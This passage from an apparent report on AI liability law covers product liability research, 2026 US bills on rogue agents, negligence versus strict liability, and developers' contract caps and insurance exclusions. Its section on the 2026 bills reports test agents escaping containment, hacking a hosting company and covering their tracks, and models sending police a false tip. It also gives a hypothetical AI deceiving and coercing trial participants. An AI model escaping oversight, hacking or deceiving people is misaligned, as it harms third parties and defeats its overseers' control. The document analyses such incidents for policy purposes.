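The proposal's success would depend on who the operator is. A large developer could pay damages, but may know nothing about how a clinic uses its system. The clinic has that knowledge, but one serious injury claim could bankrupt it, so it would need compulsory insurance. The operator must also be able to recover money from the other parties in practice. If a developer's contract excludes such claims, the clinic will pay for defects it cannot repair. The proposal covers only high-risk systems, so it would probably not apply to the agent that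 deleted the photographs.

### Does makers' liability improve safety?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that the benefits of product liability justify its costs for widely sold products. Makers of such products already face regulation and the risk of lost sales, many victims have insurance, and the American liability system costs about as much to run as it pays out. The studies they reviewed, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, did not establish that liability had made these products safer.

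If a liability system pays €10 million a year to victims who would otherwise have had insurance, and costs another €10 million a year to run, then by their argument it is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents each year exceeds the cost of the precautions by more than €10 million.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that markets and regulators often learn about dangers from lawsuits, that insurance leaves many losses uncovered, and that victims have a right to hold a wrongdoer to account. They also argue that evidence from a few products is too thin to support such a broad conclusion. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't prove that liability makes products safer.

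For AI, reputation is probably a weaker safeguard than Polinsky and Shavell assume. A chatbot with a billion users attracts plenty of scrutiny, but a dosing app with 2,000 users may injure someone before anyone reviews it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger for products that sell in small numbers. The American cost estimate may also be too high for Europe, where juries and punitive damages are rare. Public health care already pays for much of the harm from an injury, which weakens the compensation argument for liability. But the directive lets insurers sue the maker if they have taken over a victim's rights, so the maker can still face the cost.

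### Suppliers that stopped selling

Liability can also remove useful products from the market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied American medical implants. Around 1990, patients began to sue over jaw implants that contained Teflon made by the chemical company DuPont. The implant maker went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. Alarmed by these lawsuits and others over silicone breast implants, large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

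The researchers compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. Patents for the materials themselves did not fall significantly, so most of the damage to innovation occurred among the suppliers' customers. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

The developer of a general-purpose model is in a position like DuPont's. Its product goes into thousands of others, including some made by firms that could not pay for a serious injury, and joint and several liability would let their victims seek compensation from the developer. DuPont could easily give up implants because they brought in so little money. An AI developer would not abandon its business customers altogether, but it could forbid medical uses, and small health companies would then lose access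 to the best models.

The directive gives component makers more protection than DuPont had. They are liable only if their own component was defective, and they can blame the finished product's design. But DuPont's experience suggests that the cost of defending such cases can drive a supplier away even if it wins them. Patent counts are also limited evidence, because they do not show how many of the lost inventions would have helped or harmed patients.

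Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that among American manufacturers, moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation and very high costs with less. Companies that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to invent safer products, unless the expected damages would make those products unprofitable. Nobody yet knows whether the new European rules will encourage or discourage innovation by AI developers, because courts have decided no cases under them.

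### Pilots who took more care

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) tested whether users become more careful when makers stop paying. A 1994 American law ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once the aircraft were 18 years old, so the economists could compare accidents and pilots' behaviour before and after an aircraft passed that age.

The end of makers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Owners retired some of their older aircraft, and pilots made fewer night flights, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often. Makers' liability had apparently led owners to fly more and take more risks in flying.

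The finding applies best to AI systems whose users control much of the risk, such as an agent that someone allows to delete files without asking. It doesn't apply to a patient who cannot check a diagnosis, or to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Pilots also had unusually strong reasons to respond, because they risk their own lives. The father with the deleted photographs has less reason to be careful, but he still has some, because his compensation is limited and could be reduced for his own fault.

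The study also leaves out most of what a maker can do to make its product safer. A manufacturer can hardly redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so ending its liability for that aircraft reduces safety only slightly. But an AI developer can change its system every week, so ending its liability would weaken its reason to repair faults for all its users at once. The 13.6% figure does not measure that loss.

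## Developers and agents that act on their own: the American bills of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents took part, tried to steal data and covered their tracks, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health website around September. By early October, Anthropic had disclosed that its models sent a false tip to police during testing.

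In Colorado and Miami, the difficulty was dividing a loss between a developer and someone who used its product. In these incidents, the developer was running its own model, and the victims had no contract with it. It is unclear whether American law makes the developer pay at all. On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability for what agents do, especially for the companies that develop the models.

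### A hacking law written for people

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that nobody at the AI companies told their agents to hack anyone. A former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit told Johnson that he would not bring charges under the law's present wording.

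Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face incident would make them read like an indictment with a confession in it.

One lawyer whom Johnson interviewed thinks prosecutors could still prove knowledge, because only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had no idea that its agents might do this. But a developer may know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is currently inside a particular company's server. The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* similarly distinguished between expecting some false answers and knowing that a given answer was false. Repeated incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge. By 13 October prosecutors had filed no charges, according to Mills, though California's attorney general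 had opened an inquiry.

The Act also lets victims sue, but they have to prove a violation first, so they face the same problem of intent. It expressly bars civil claims under it for negligent software design, which is roughly what a victim of an escaped agent would want to allege.

### What a victim would have to prove in negligence

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a small web-hosting firm's systems during a developer's test. It damages no equipment, but the firm spends $300,000 to hire investigators and notify its customers. The firm sues the developer for negligence.

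The firm's loss is purely economic, so a court may hold that the developer owed it no duty of care. If there was a duty, the firm has to show what a careful developer would have done. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents define how careful companies must be with such tools. Vicarious liability is unlikely to help the firm either, because an AI system cannot legally commit a wrong.

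Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that if an agent commits an act that would be criminal if a person did it, "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That could happen, but many victims would be able to hold someone liable. Most juries would think a developer careless if it left a test machine connected to the internet for no good reason. Ohm told the senators that state tort law is flexible enough to deal with such cases, and that the Federal Trade Commission could treat them as unfair trade practices. The gap in liability is widest when the developer took the usual precautions, or when the victim lost only money.

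If the false tip had led police to search an innocent person's house, a human informant who knew it was false would have committed a crime in most places. The developer knew nothing about the tip, so the householder would have to show that careless testing caused the search.

Victims also need to know who harmed them. Ohm said that no law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks or misuses their most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill described by CFO Dive, would require developers to report critical safety incidents. Without such a duty, a developer pays only for break-ins that it admits or that victims trace to it.

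### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable." David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, has also argued that existing liability laws work better than new rules. On 29 September AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). On 9 October a White House task force told companies to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to.

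A respectable argument for this policy is that a developer knows far more about its models than a regulator does and, if it expects to pay for the harm, will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. But the argument depends on the developer expecting to pay. Eastland reports that it is still unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and how far users share the responsibility.

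The administration's allies have also not agreed that developers should pay for everything. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers would not be liable for third parties' misuse of their tools. The framework also warns Congress against open-ended liability.

### Four proposals in Congress

The table compares four federal proposals. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse.

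| Proposal | Status | Developer's liability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Announced on 1 October 2026 | For hacking by its agents, if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that they could hack |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 | For harm by its agents, even if it took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee | For carelessness, broken warranties and dangerous defects |
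| RISE Act (Lummis) | Introduced in June 2025 | A shield against many claims when licensed professionals use its product |

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the hacking law. It would make operators of agents liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. As 葉 reports, operators and developers would both face criminal as well as civil penalties, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

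A "should have known" standard would remove the problem of proving developers' intent. After the summer of 2026, a company that tests capable agents could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect hacking. The dispute would instead be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence case. That threshold is unobjectionable for compensation but unusually low for a crime. Before the announcement, Hawley had spoken of *reckless* design, which would be easier to defend as a basis for prison.

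Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, goes further. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Because reasonable care would be no defence, the hosting firm would not need an expert on how to contain agents, but it would still have to prove that the developer's agent caused its loss.

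### The widest bill and its gaps

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. A victim could sue on the grounds that the developer was careless in its design or warnings, that it broke an express promise about the product, or that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. In the last case, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

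Two definitions make the bill much wider than ordinary product liability. "Harm" includes financial injury, so the woman who paid $200 for the wrong battery could claim if she proved a defect or carelessness. "Design" includes a product's unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not argue that an agent's hacking ability was separate from its design.

Yet the bill would probably not help the hosting firm. Its test for defects applies at the time of sale or distribution, and a developer has not sold or distributed a model that it is still testing. The bill's list of who may sue includes attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals but omits companies, although its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". A drafter could fix both problems in a few lines.

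Under the bill, if the developer is bankrupt or out of reach of American courts, the deployer is liable in its place and can try to recover the money later. If both are at fault, each is jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That wording contradicts itself, because a party that owes only its own portion is only severally liable, so a court would have to decide which rule applies.

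Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set American AI back. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, complains that the bill bases a federal system on findings about chatbots that no court had yet tested. The bill's definition of an AI system is more open to criticism, because it covers any software that uses computational methods to help with predictions or decisions, which could include a spreadsheet.

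The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of March 2026, would instead impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would override some state AI laws but let states give people more protection than it does.

### The bill that would narrow developers' exposure

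Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act is based on the idea that professionals should be responsible for their own work. As PYMNTS reports, it would override state liability rules to protect AI developers, but only where a licensed professional uses the product. A developer would have to disclose how its system works to qualify for this protection, and would lose it for reckless or wilful misconduct.

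This would change little for fabricated citations, because the courts already make the lawyer pay. It would matter for a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis, and the patient would depend on the doctor's insurance for the whole loss. In the economic models of AI advice discussed earlier, such a rule works well only if buyers can see how accurate a tool is. The disclosure condition is therefore the most important part of the bill, and the published description of a model would have to include reliable error rates for buyers to judge its accuracy.

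None of the four bills settles who pays when an agent books an unsuitable hotel or exceeds a budget through a software error. Another Senate bill, S. 5051, would have the government identify standards for verifying agents and their users' consent, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also leaves open who is liable for such mistakes.

### Chatbots as products

Courts have begun to apply product liability to consumer chatbots without waiting for Congress. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product because the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the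 ideas it expressed.

That distinction avoids a serious obstacle. If everything a chatbot produced counted only as speech, a claim over it would look more like *Walters* or the claim against the Austrian newspaper that gave bad advice about horseradish. Design claims concern things like whether the app checked users' ages. But design is hard to separate from speech when the alleged defect is that the chatbot kept saying harmful things. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, without a finding that the app was defective.

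The parents of a teenager who died in April 2025 have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. They allege that the system detected that their son was in crisis but encouraged his isolation and put his engagement ahead of his safety. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* lists claims including strict liability and negligence over both the product's design and its warnings. Because the parents pleaded both, a jury could find the product defective even if it decides that OpenAI took reasonable care.

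OpenAI answered that the boy had broken its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The terms-of-use defence is strongest where a user has deliberately got around a safeguard that works for nearly everyone else. It is weaker in general because product liability normally covers misuse that a maker can foresee, and a company with more than a billion users can foresee that some are children and some are in distress. A rule in the terms is easy to write but prevents little harm unless the company enforces it. If breaking the terms were a complete defence, a developer could escape liability by forbidding the most dangerous uses, much as a hiring vendor in Colorado might by writing a narrow manual. A court can still treat the breach as one fact among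 several when it decides what caused the harm.

The AI LEAD Act would weaken the defence further. It would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, and it would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18.

### How far negligence goes

Whether the developer took reasonable precautions matters under Hawley and Murphy's bill but not under Trahan's draft. Which of the two is better depends partly on how much ordinary negligence law can already achieve. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey conclude in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for the research organisation RAND, that negligence law exposes careless developers to substantial liability. A developer that skips the safety practices of the leading companies, such as testing its models for dangerous behaviour, increases its risk of being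 held liable. They also find much uncertainty about liability for misuse by third parties, which courts in different states may treat differently.

On this view, negligence law gives developers a reason to copy the industry's best practice, and it does not hold a company liable if it has done everything that could reasonably be asked. The law also improves as courts decide cases, because once a court has held that a test needed stronger isolation, every developer knows what is required.

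Weil thinks this is not enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts applying negligence ask whether a developer left out a specific, known precaution, and are unlikely to ask whether it should have trained or released the model at all. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a developer can take every known precaution and still impose a large risk on others. He proposes that courts treat developing such models as an abnormally dangerous activity, which brings strict liability.

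An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose that even after the developer takes every known precaution, a large test of agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $400 million of harm, so the expected loss is $400,000. The test is worth $380,000 to the developer. Research into better containment would cost $150,000 per test and halve the expected loss.

| | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
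|---|---|---|
| Does the developer pay for the research? | No | Yes |
| Does it run the test? | Yes | Yes |
| Expected harm to others | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Who bears that harm? | The victims | The developer |
| Developer's expected gain | $380,000 | $30,000 |
| Total gain or loss to everyone | −$20,000 | $30,000 |

A court would rarely find a company negligent for failing to invent a precaution, so only a strictly liable developer has a financial reason to look for one. This extends Shavell's argument about activity levels to research.

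But the developer seldom receives the whole benefit of a test. Suppose no better containment exists, and the test would also teach other companies and the public something worth $100,000 about how agents fail. The test is then worth $480,000 in total, more than the expected harm, but a strictly liable developer would cancel it. Losing such tests matters because the incidents of 2026 happened in tests, and developers use tests to find dangerous behaviour before customers do. The problem is smaller if the developer is also strictly liable for what the released model does, since a company that stopped testing would pay for the failures it missed.

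Ohm urged the senators to adopt strict liability for developers, and The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that it would shift risk from society to companies that seek vast revenues. The argument is most convincing for the incidents that began this dispute, because the developer ran the agents, chose the test, and controlled almost every precaution, while the hosting firm could do little to protect itself against a thousand persistent agents. If a user had set the agents' goal, his carelessness would matter too, and strict liability for the developer alone would give the user less reason to be careful.

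### When the user cannot pay

Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analysed that second situation in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), asking when a product's maker should pay for harm that a consumer does to a stranger with it. They concluded that the maker should pay nothing if consumers can pay for all the harm they cause. If consumers cannot, and are otherwise alike, the best rule makes the consumer pay as much as he can and the maker pay the rest.

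Suppose each user of an agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing a stranger $100,000 of harm. The developer could spend $200 per user on a safeguard that would halve that chance and so prevent $500 of expected harm.

| User's assets and the rule | Safeguard's yearly value to the user | Safeguard's yearly value to the developer | Does the developer add it? | Strangers' uncompensated loss per user |
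|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more, user liable | $500 | $0 | Yes, because users will pay for it | $0 |
| $10,000, user liable | $50 | $0 | No | $900 |
| $10,000, developer covers the shortfall | $50 | $450 | Yes | $0 |

In the first row, making the developer liable would add nothing and would even do harm, because users would have less reason to be careful and careful users would pay the same price as careless ones. In the second row, users can lose only a tenth of the harm they cause, so they will not pay for the safeguard. Too many people will also use the agent. Someone who values it at $300 a year will buy it at a low price, although its total cost to everyone, with the safeguard, is $700.

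The third rule corrects both problems. The developer adds the safeguard and has to charge at least $650 to cover the $200 safeguard and the $450 expected shortfall. The user still expects to pay $50 in damages, so he faces the full cost of $700. He also has $10,000 at stake, which gives him some reason to be careful.

Hay and Spier show that this rule can go wrong when users differ. Suppose half of the users can pay in full and the developer cannot tell which. The shortfall it must cover then averages $225, so it charges everyone $425. A hospital that pays for its own accidents faces a total cost of $925, so it will refuse an agent worth $900 to it, although the true cost is only $700. A user with $10,000 faces a total cost of $475, so it will buy an agent worth $500 to it whose true cost is $700. Leaving all the liability with users may then be better. A developer could avoid much of this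 problem by requiring business customers to prove they were insured and charging them less.

The rule would suit McGee, the driver who owed $86 million, and the mock-juror cases in which the user had no money. The AI LEAD Act does roughly the reverse by making the deployer cover what a bankrupt developer cannot pay. That protects the victim and gives businesses a reason to avoid developers that could not pay, but it could ruin a small business for a defect it could not have found.

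### Harms no developer could pay for

Hay and Spier's solution requires a maker that can pay. Some harms that worry legislators would cost more than any company could pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $50 million. It would turn down a $300 million precaution that removed the danger. Strict liability does not help, since the company could not pay the full damages under either rule.

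Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, when the same failure causes a smaller harm. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some suffer lasting injuries. This system's faults came to light through limited harm, but a similar system with larger aims might have waited until it could do far more damage. Under his proposal, a court would award punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked, in addition to compensation for the injuries.

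In the numerical example, the developer would not have to pay for $950 million of the expected yearly harm. If a near miss of this kind has a 10% chance of happening each year, punitive damages of $9.5 billion per near miss would add that $950 million to the developer's expected liability. The developer would then expect to lose $1 billion a year and would buy the precaution.

The first of three objections is legal. If the near miss did $2 million of harm, the punitive award would be 4,750 times the compensation. The Supreme Court has held that few awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and it does not let juries punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Most states also allow punitive damages only for conduct much worse than carelessness. A legislature could instead charge the same sum as a fee or fine, which would avoid some of these limits and would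 not give one victim a fortune.

Estimating the yearly risk is harder. The right award would be $950 million if the true risk were 1 in 100,000, and $95 billion if it were 1 in 1,000. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors were much better at ranking the parties' fault than at measuring it, and a jury would be no better at estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

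A developer might also learn to avoid near misses without reducing the larger danger. It could train its agents to avoid the small failures that victims notice, or disclose them more slowly. Weil would award more of the damages in cases where precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. That is sensible, but the court would have to make another judgment about the technology.

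He also proposes compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer would charge for the risk before any harm happened and could refuse a developer that took too few precautions. Insurance could cover the hosting firm's $300,000 or even several billion dollars, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion. Some insurers already exclude AI losses from business policies. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a common fund, but the law caps their liability at the total of the two, so the public bears the risk of the worst accidents.

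The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the campaign group offers to state legislatures, would make frontier developers, the few companies that train or control the most advanced models, strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to its findings, such harm can be too large for victims or deployers to absorb or insure, which is a good reason not to leave it with them. But the same difficulty arises here, because the bill applies strict liability only to catastrophes, where developers are least likely to be able to pay, and leaves smaller harms, where strict liability would work best, to other law.

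In comparing liability with regulation, Shavell gives as one reason for direct safety rules that those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it. The administration's preference for lawsuits is therefore easier to defend for harms like the break-in at Hugging Face, which a large developer can pay for many times over, than for the disasters people fear most.

### The person who misuses a general tool

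The incidents in testing had no human wrongdoer, but many other cases will. At the Senate hearing, a security executive described an attacker who had entered a water utility's control network with guidance from an AI model.

The case for holding only the attacker liable is strong. He chose the target and knew he was breaking the law, while the model's developer saw at most requests that resembled a security tester's. People seem to share this intuition, since participants in Carro and Lagnado's study put most of the blame on a user who had told the AI to hack. Criminals can use almost any useful tool, and a developer that had to pay for every crime would refuse many legitimate requests or raise its prices for everyone. Where users can pay, Hay and Spier's result supports leaving the loss with them.

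However, criminals usually cannot pay, and many are never caught. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, warns that a court may find that the criminal's act cuts off the developer's liability, leaving the victim unpaid. It recommends that Congress establish joint and several liability for harms involving AI systems and consider limits on indemnities for powerful developers. The developer would then cover what the criminal could not, much as in the third row of the table.

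Full liability for the shortfall would still be harsh on a developer that had done everything reasonable to stop the attacker. A rule like the one in the Hawley–Murphy bill suits deliberate misuse better. It would make the developer pay if it omitted reasonable safeguards, such as refusing obvious hacking requests or suspending accounts that repeatedly make them. The rule would place only a modest burden on honest users. When an agent does wrong without being told to, there is no other culprit, so the argument for Trahan's stricter standard is stronger.

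### Small and open-weight developers

A large company can spread the cost of liability over millions of customers, but a start-up or a university laboratory cannot. Compulsory insurance might cost a small developer more than it earns. The Future of Life Institute's model bill therefore exempts start-ups, university researchers, deployers and ordinary software developers. The exemption depends more on how dangerous a model is than on the size of its developer, because few small organisations can train the most advanced models. The AI LEAD Act has no comparable exemption, so a student who publishes a small model would count as a developer.

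Exempting a small company that built a dangerous system would be a mistake. It has less to lose from causing a disaster than OpenAI does, so liability already restrains it less. Direct rules or an insurance requirement would matter more for such a company.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The developers cannot then monitor how people use it, fix every copy or withdraw it after an incident, and users can remove its safeguards. Liability cannot make developers take precautions they can no longer take. A developer that gives a model away also earns no direct income from it to pay damages. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban such models, which they said strengthen defences and make AI more transparent.

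But the developer controls the decision to publish and can test how the model behaves with its safeguards removed. It is therefore reasonable to hold the developer liable for a careless release, even if it is not reasonable to hold it liable for every later use. LawAI suggests adjusting developers' duties according to whether a harm can be contained and remedied, which would require more testing before an irreversible release than before one the company can reverse the same day.

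The AI LEAD Act would protect an open-weight developer from strict liability when the sole cause of the harm was a "substantial modification" by someone else that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate. Users are known to strip safeguards from open models, so a developer would find it hard to prove that it had not anticipated this. The protection would therefore mostly cover unusual changes, and the developer would still bear the risk of the most predictable kind of misuse.

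## Who pays after contracts and insurance: liability caps, indemnities and exclusions

The bills in Congress would decide whom a victim can sue. After the victim wins, contracts and insurance policies can still shift the loss to someone else.

Suppose a heating contractor pays a developer $60,000 a year to use its AI model and builds an agent on it to answer customers' questions about their boilers. The agent tells the caretaker of an apartment building to set the pressure far too high. A pipe bursts, the water does $2 million of damage, and a court orders the contractor to pay the building's owner for all of it. The contractor then tries to recover the money from the developer and from its own insurer.

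### What the developer owes its customer

If the contract caps damages at twelve months' fees, the developer owes at most $60,000, or 3% of the $2 million loss. The contractor bears at least the remaining $1.94 million.

Such caps are normal. State of AI reports that 88% of AI vendors capped their liability in a March 2025 count by TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap liability at twelve months' fees, as did the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. OpenAI has since replaced that version, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, but the agreement still has a cap with exceptions. ConductAtlas also quotes a similar twelve-month cap from the developer Cohere.

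| | Anthropic's business terms | OpenAI's business agreement (May 2025) | OpenAI's consumer terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that answers are accurate | None | None | None |
| Most the developer owes for an ordinary error | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is more |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions | Excluded |
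| Copyright claims over the model's output | Developer pays, without a cap | Developer pays, without a cap | No promise |
| Claims the customer must cover | Those over its own data or prohibited uses | Those over its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Those over its use of the service, if it is a business |

The contractor may not get even $60,000. It needs a ground for its claim, but both developers refuse to promise accuracy and make the customer responsible for checking the output. OpenAI does promise that its service will match its documentation, but the documentation is unlikely to mention boiler pressures. Only 17% of the AI contracts in the TermScout count made that promise. Both developers also exclude liability for indirect losses, and a court might treat the contractor's debt to the building's owner as an indirect loss.

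OpenAI's agreement lifts the liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, although they apply only as far as the law allows. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms outside Europe, does not let a company contract out of liability for deliberately injuring someone.

Anthropic also requires its business customers to warn their users against relying on factual statements without checking them. An airline that ran a chatbot like Air Canada's on Anthropic's model would have to give this general warning, even if a court later gave it little weight.

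### Copyright claims

Developers accept far more liability for copyright claims. If an author sues the contractor because the model's output copied her work, both Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend the case and pay the damages. The developer could therefore owe all of a $2 million copyright judgment, but at most $60,000 for a $2 million flood.

JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Adobe, IBM and Google among the companies that had offered similar copyright protection by the end of 2023, though generally not for free versions. Smaller vendors seem less likely to offer it, since only 33% of those in the TermScout count offered to cover intellectual property claims.

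These indemnities have wide exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that the customer modified or combined with another company's products. They also exclude trademark claims and cases in which the customer ignored OpenAI's filters. A marketing team that edits a generated paragraph and pastes it into another company's web software could lose its protection both for the edit and for the combination.

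Treating copying differently from wrong answers makes good economic sense. Only the developer knows what it trained the model on, so it can usually prevent copying more cheaply than its customers can, and one legal defence may cover all of them. Whether an agent gives the wrong boiler pressure depends partly on how the contractor set it up. But the developer also has a less principled reason for the distinction, which is that wrong answers are much more common than copyright judgments.

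### If the victim sues the developer

The building's owner never agreed to the cap, so he could sue the developer for the full $2 million if he can prove the model was defective or the developer was careless.

OpenAI's agreement would then let it recover the money from the contractor, because customers must cover outsiders' claims related to the applications they build. The cap does not apply to this indemnity, so the contractor could owe OpenAI $2 million for the same error, while OpenAI would owe the contractor at most $60,000. A court might refuse to apply the clause to OpenAI's own carelessness, which the clause does not mention, and Colorado voids promises to indemnify a company for its own discrimination. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower and covers claims related to the data its customers supply and to uses that break its rules.

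A customer's indemnity protects the developer only as far as the customer can pay. If the flood bankrupts the contractor, a developer that has lost a lawsuit to the building's owner bears the loss itself.

### What consumers agree to

The traveller whose agent bought a useless $1,200 ticket would also face a liability cap. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, and a user of the free version at most $100. She could take the claim to small claims court instead of arbitration, but the cap would apply there too.

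The traveller would first have to overcome OpenAI's rules for agents, which make users responsible for "transactions made on your behalf". OpenAI also tells users to set clear instructions, monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. The card rules described earlier would then leave the loss with her or the airline, unless a promise like American Express's covers it.

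Anthropic's consumer terms set the same cap of twelve months' payments or $100, as quoted by ConductAtlas. According to another ConductAtlas record, they also require consumers to cover Anthropic's losses from a "breach or alleged breach" of the terms, so a user might have to pay legal costs over an accusation that proves false. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

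### Where the law overrides the terms

In countries and states that do not allow such limits on liability, OpenAI's consumer terms apply them only as far as local law permits. American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. The commercial code that most states use also presumes that a seller of consumer goods cannot exclude damages for personal injury, but a chatbot on a remote server may not count as goods.

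European consumers have more protection. Under EU law, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. The Product Liability Directive stops a developer from limiting what it owes for an injury or for lost private data. In Britain, a business cannot exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. OpenAI has separate terms for these countries. ConductAtlas' *Business Use Addendum* shows that the EU version puts the liability cap in an addendum for business users.

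Even if these laws remove a cap, a European traveller with a useless ticket would still have to show that the developer broke its contract or was at fault. The laws mainly protect consumers, so they would do little for the heating contractor.

### The insurer's answer

American businesses usually carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses that fitted the general wording. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" coverage with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that their ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never factored into premiums.

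In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms most of these insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They define it as a learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, which clearly covers the boiler agent.

| Form | What it excludes if generative AI was involved | Would the policy still cover the flood? |
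|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | No |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation | Yes |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in separate policies for products and finished work | No |

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed with state regulators to use these forms or their own versions. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state filing records by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 of them were in force.

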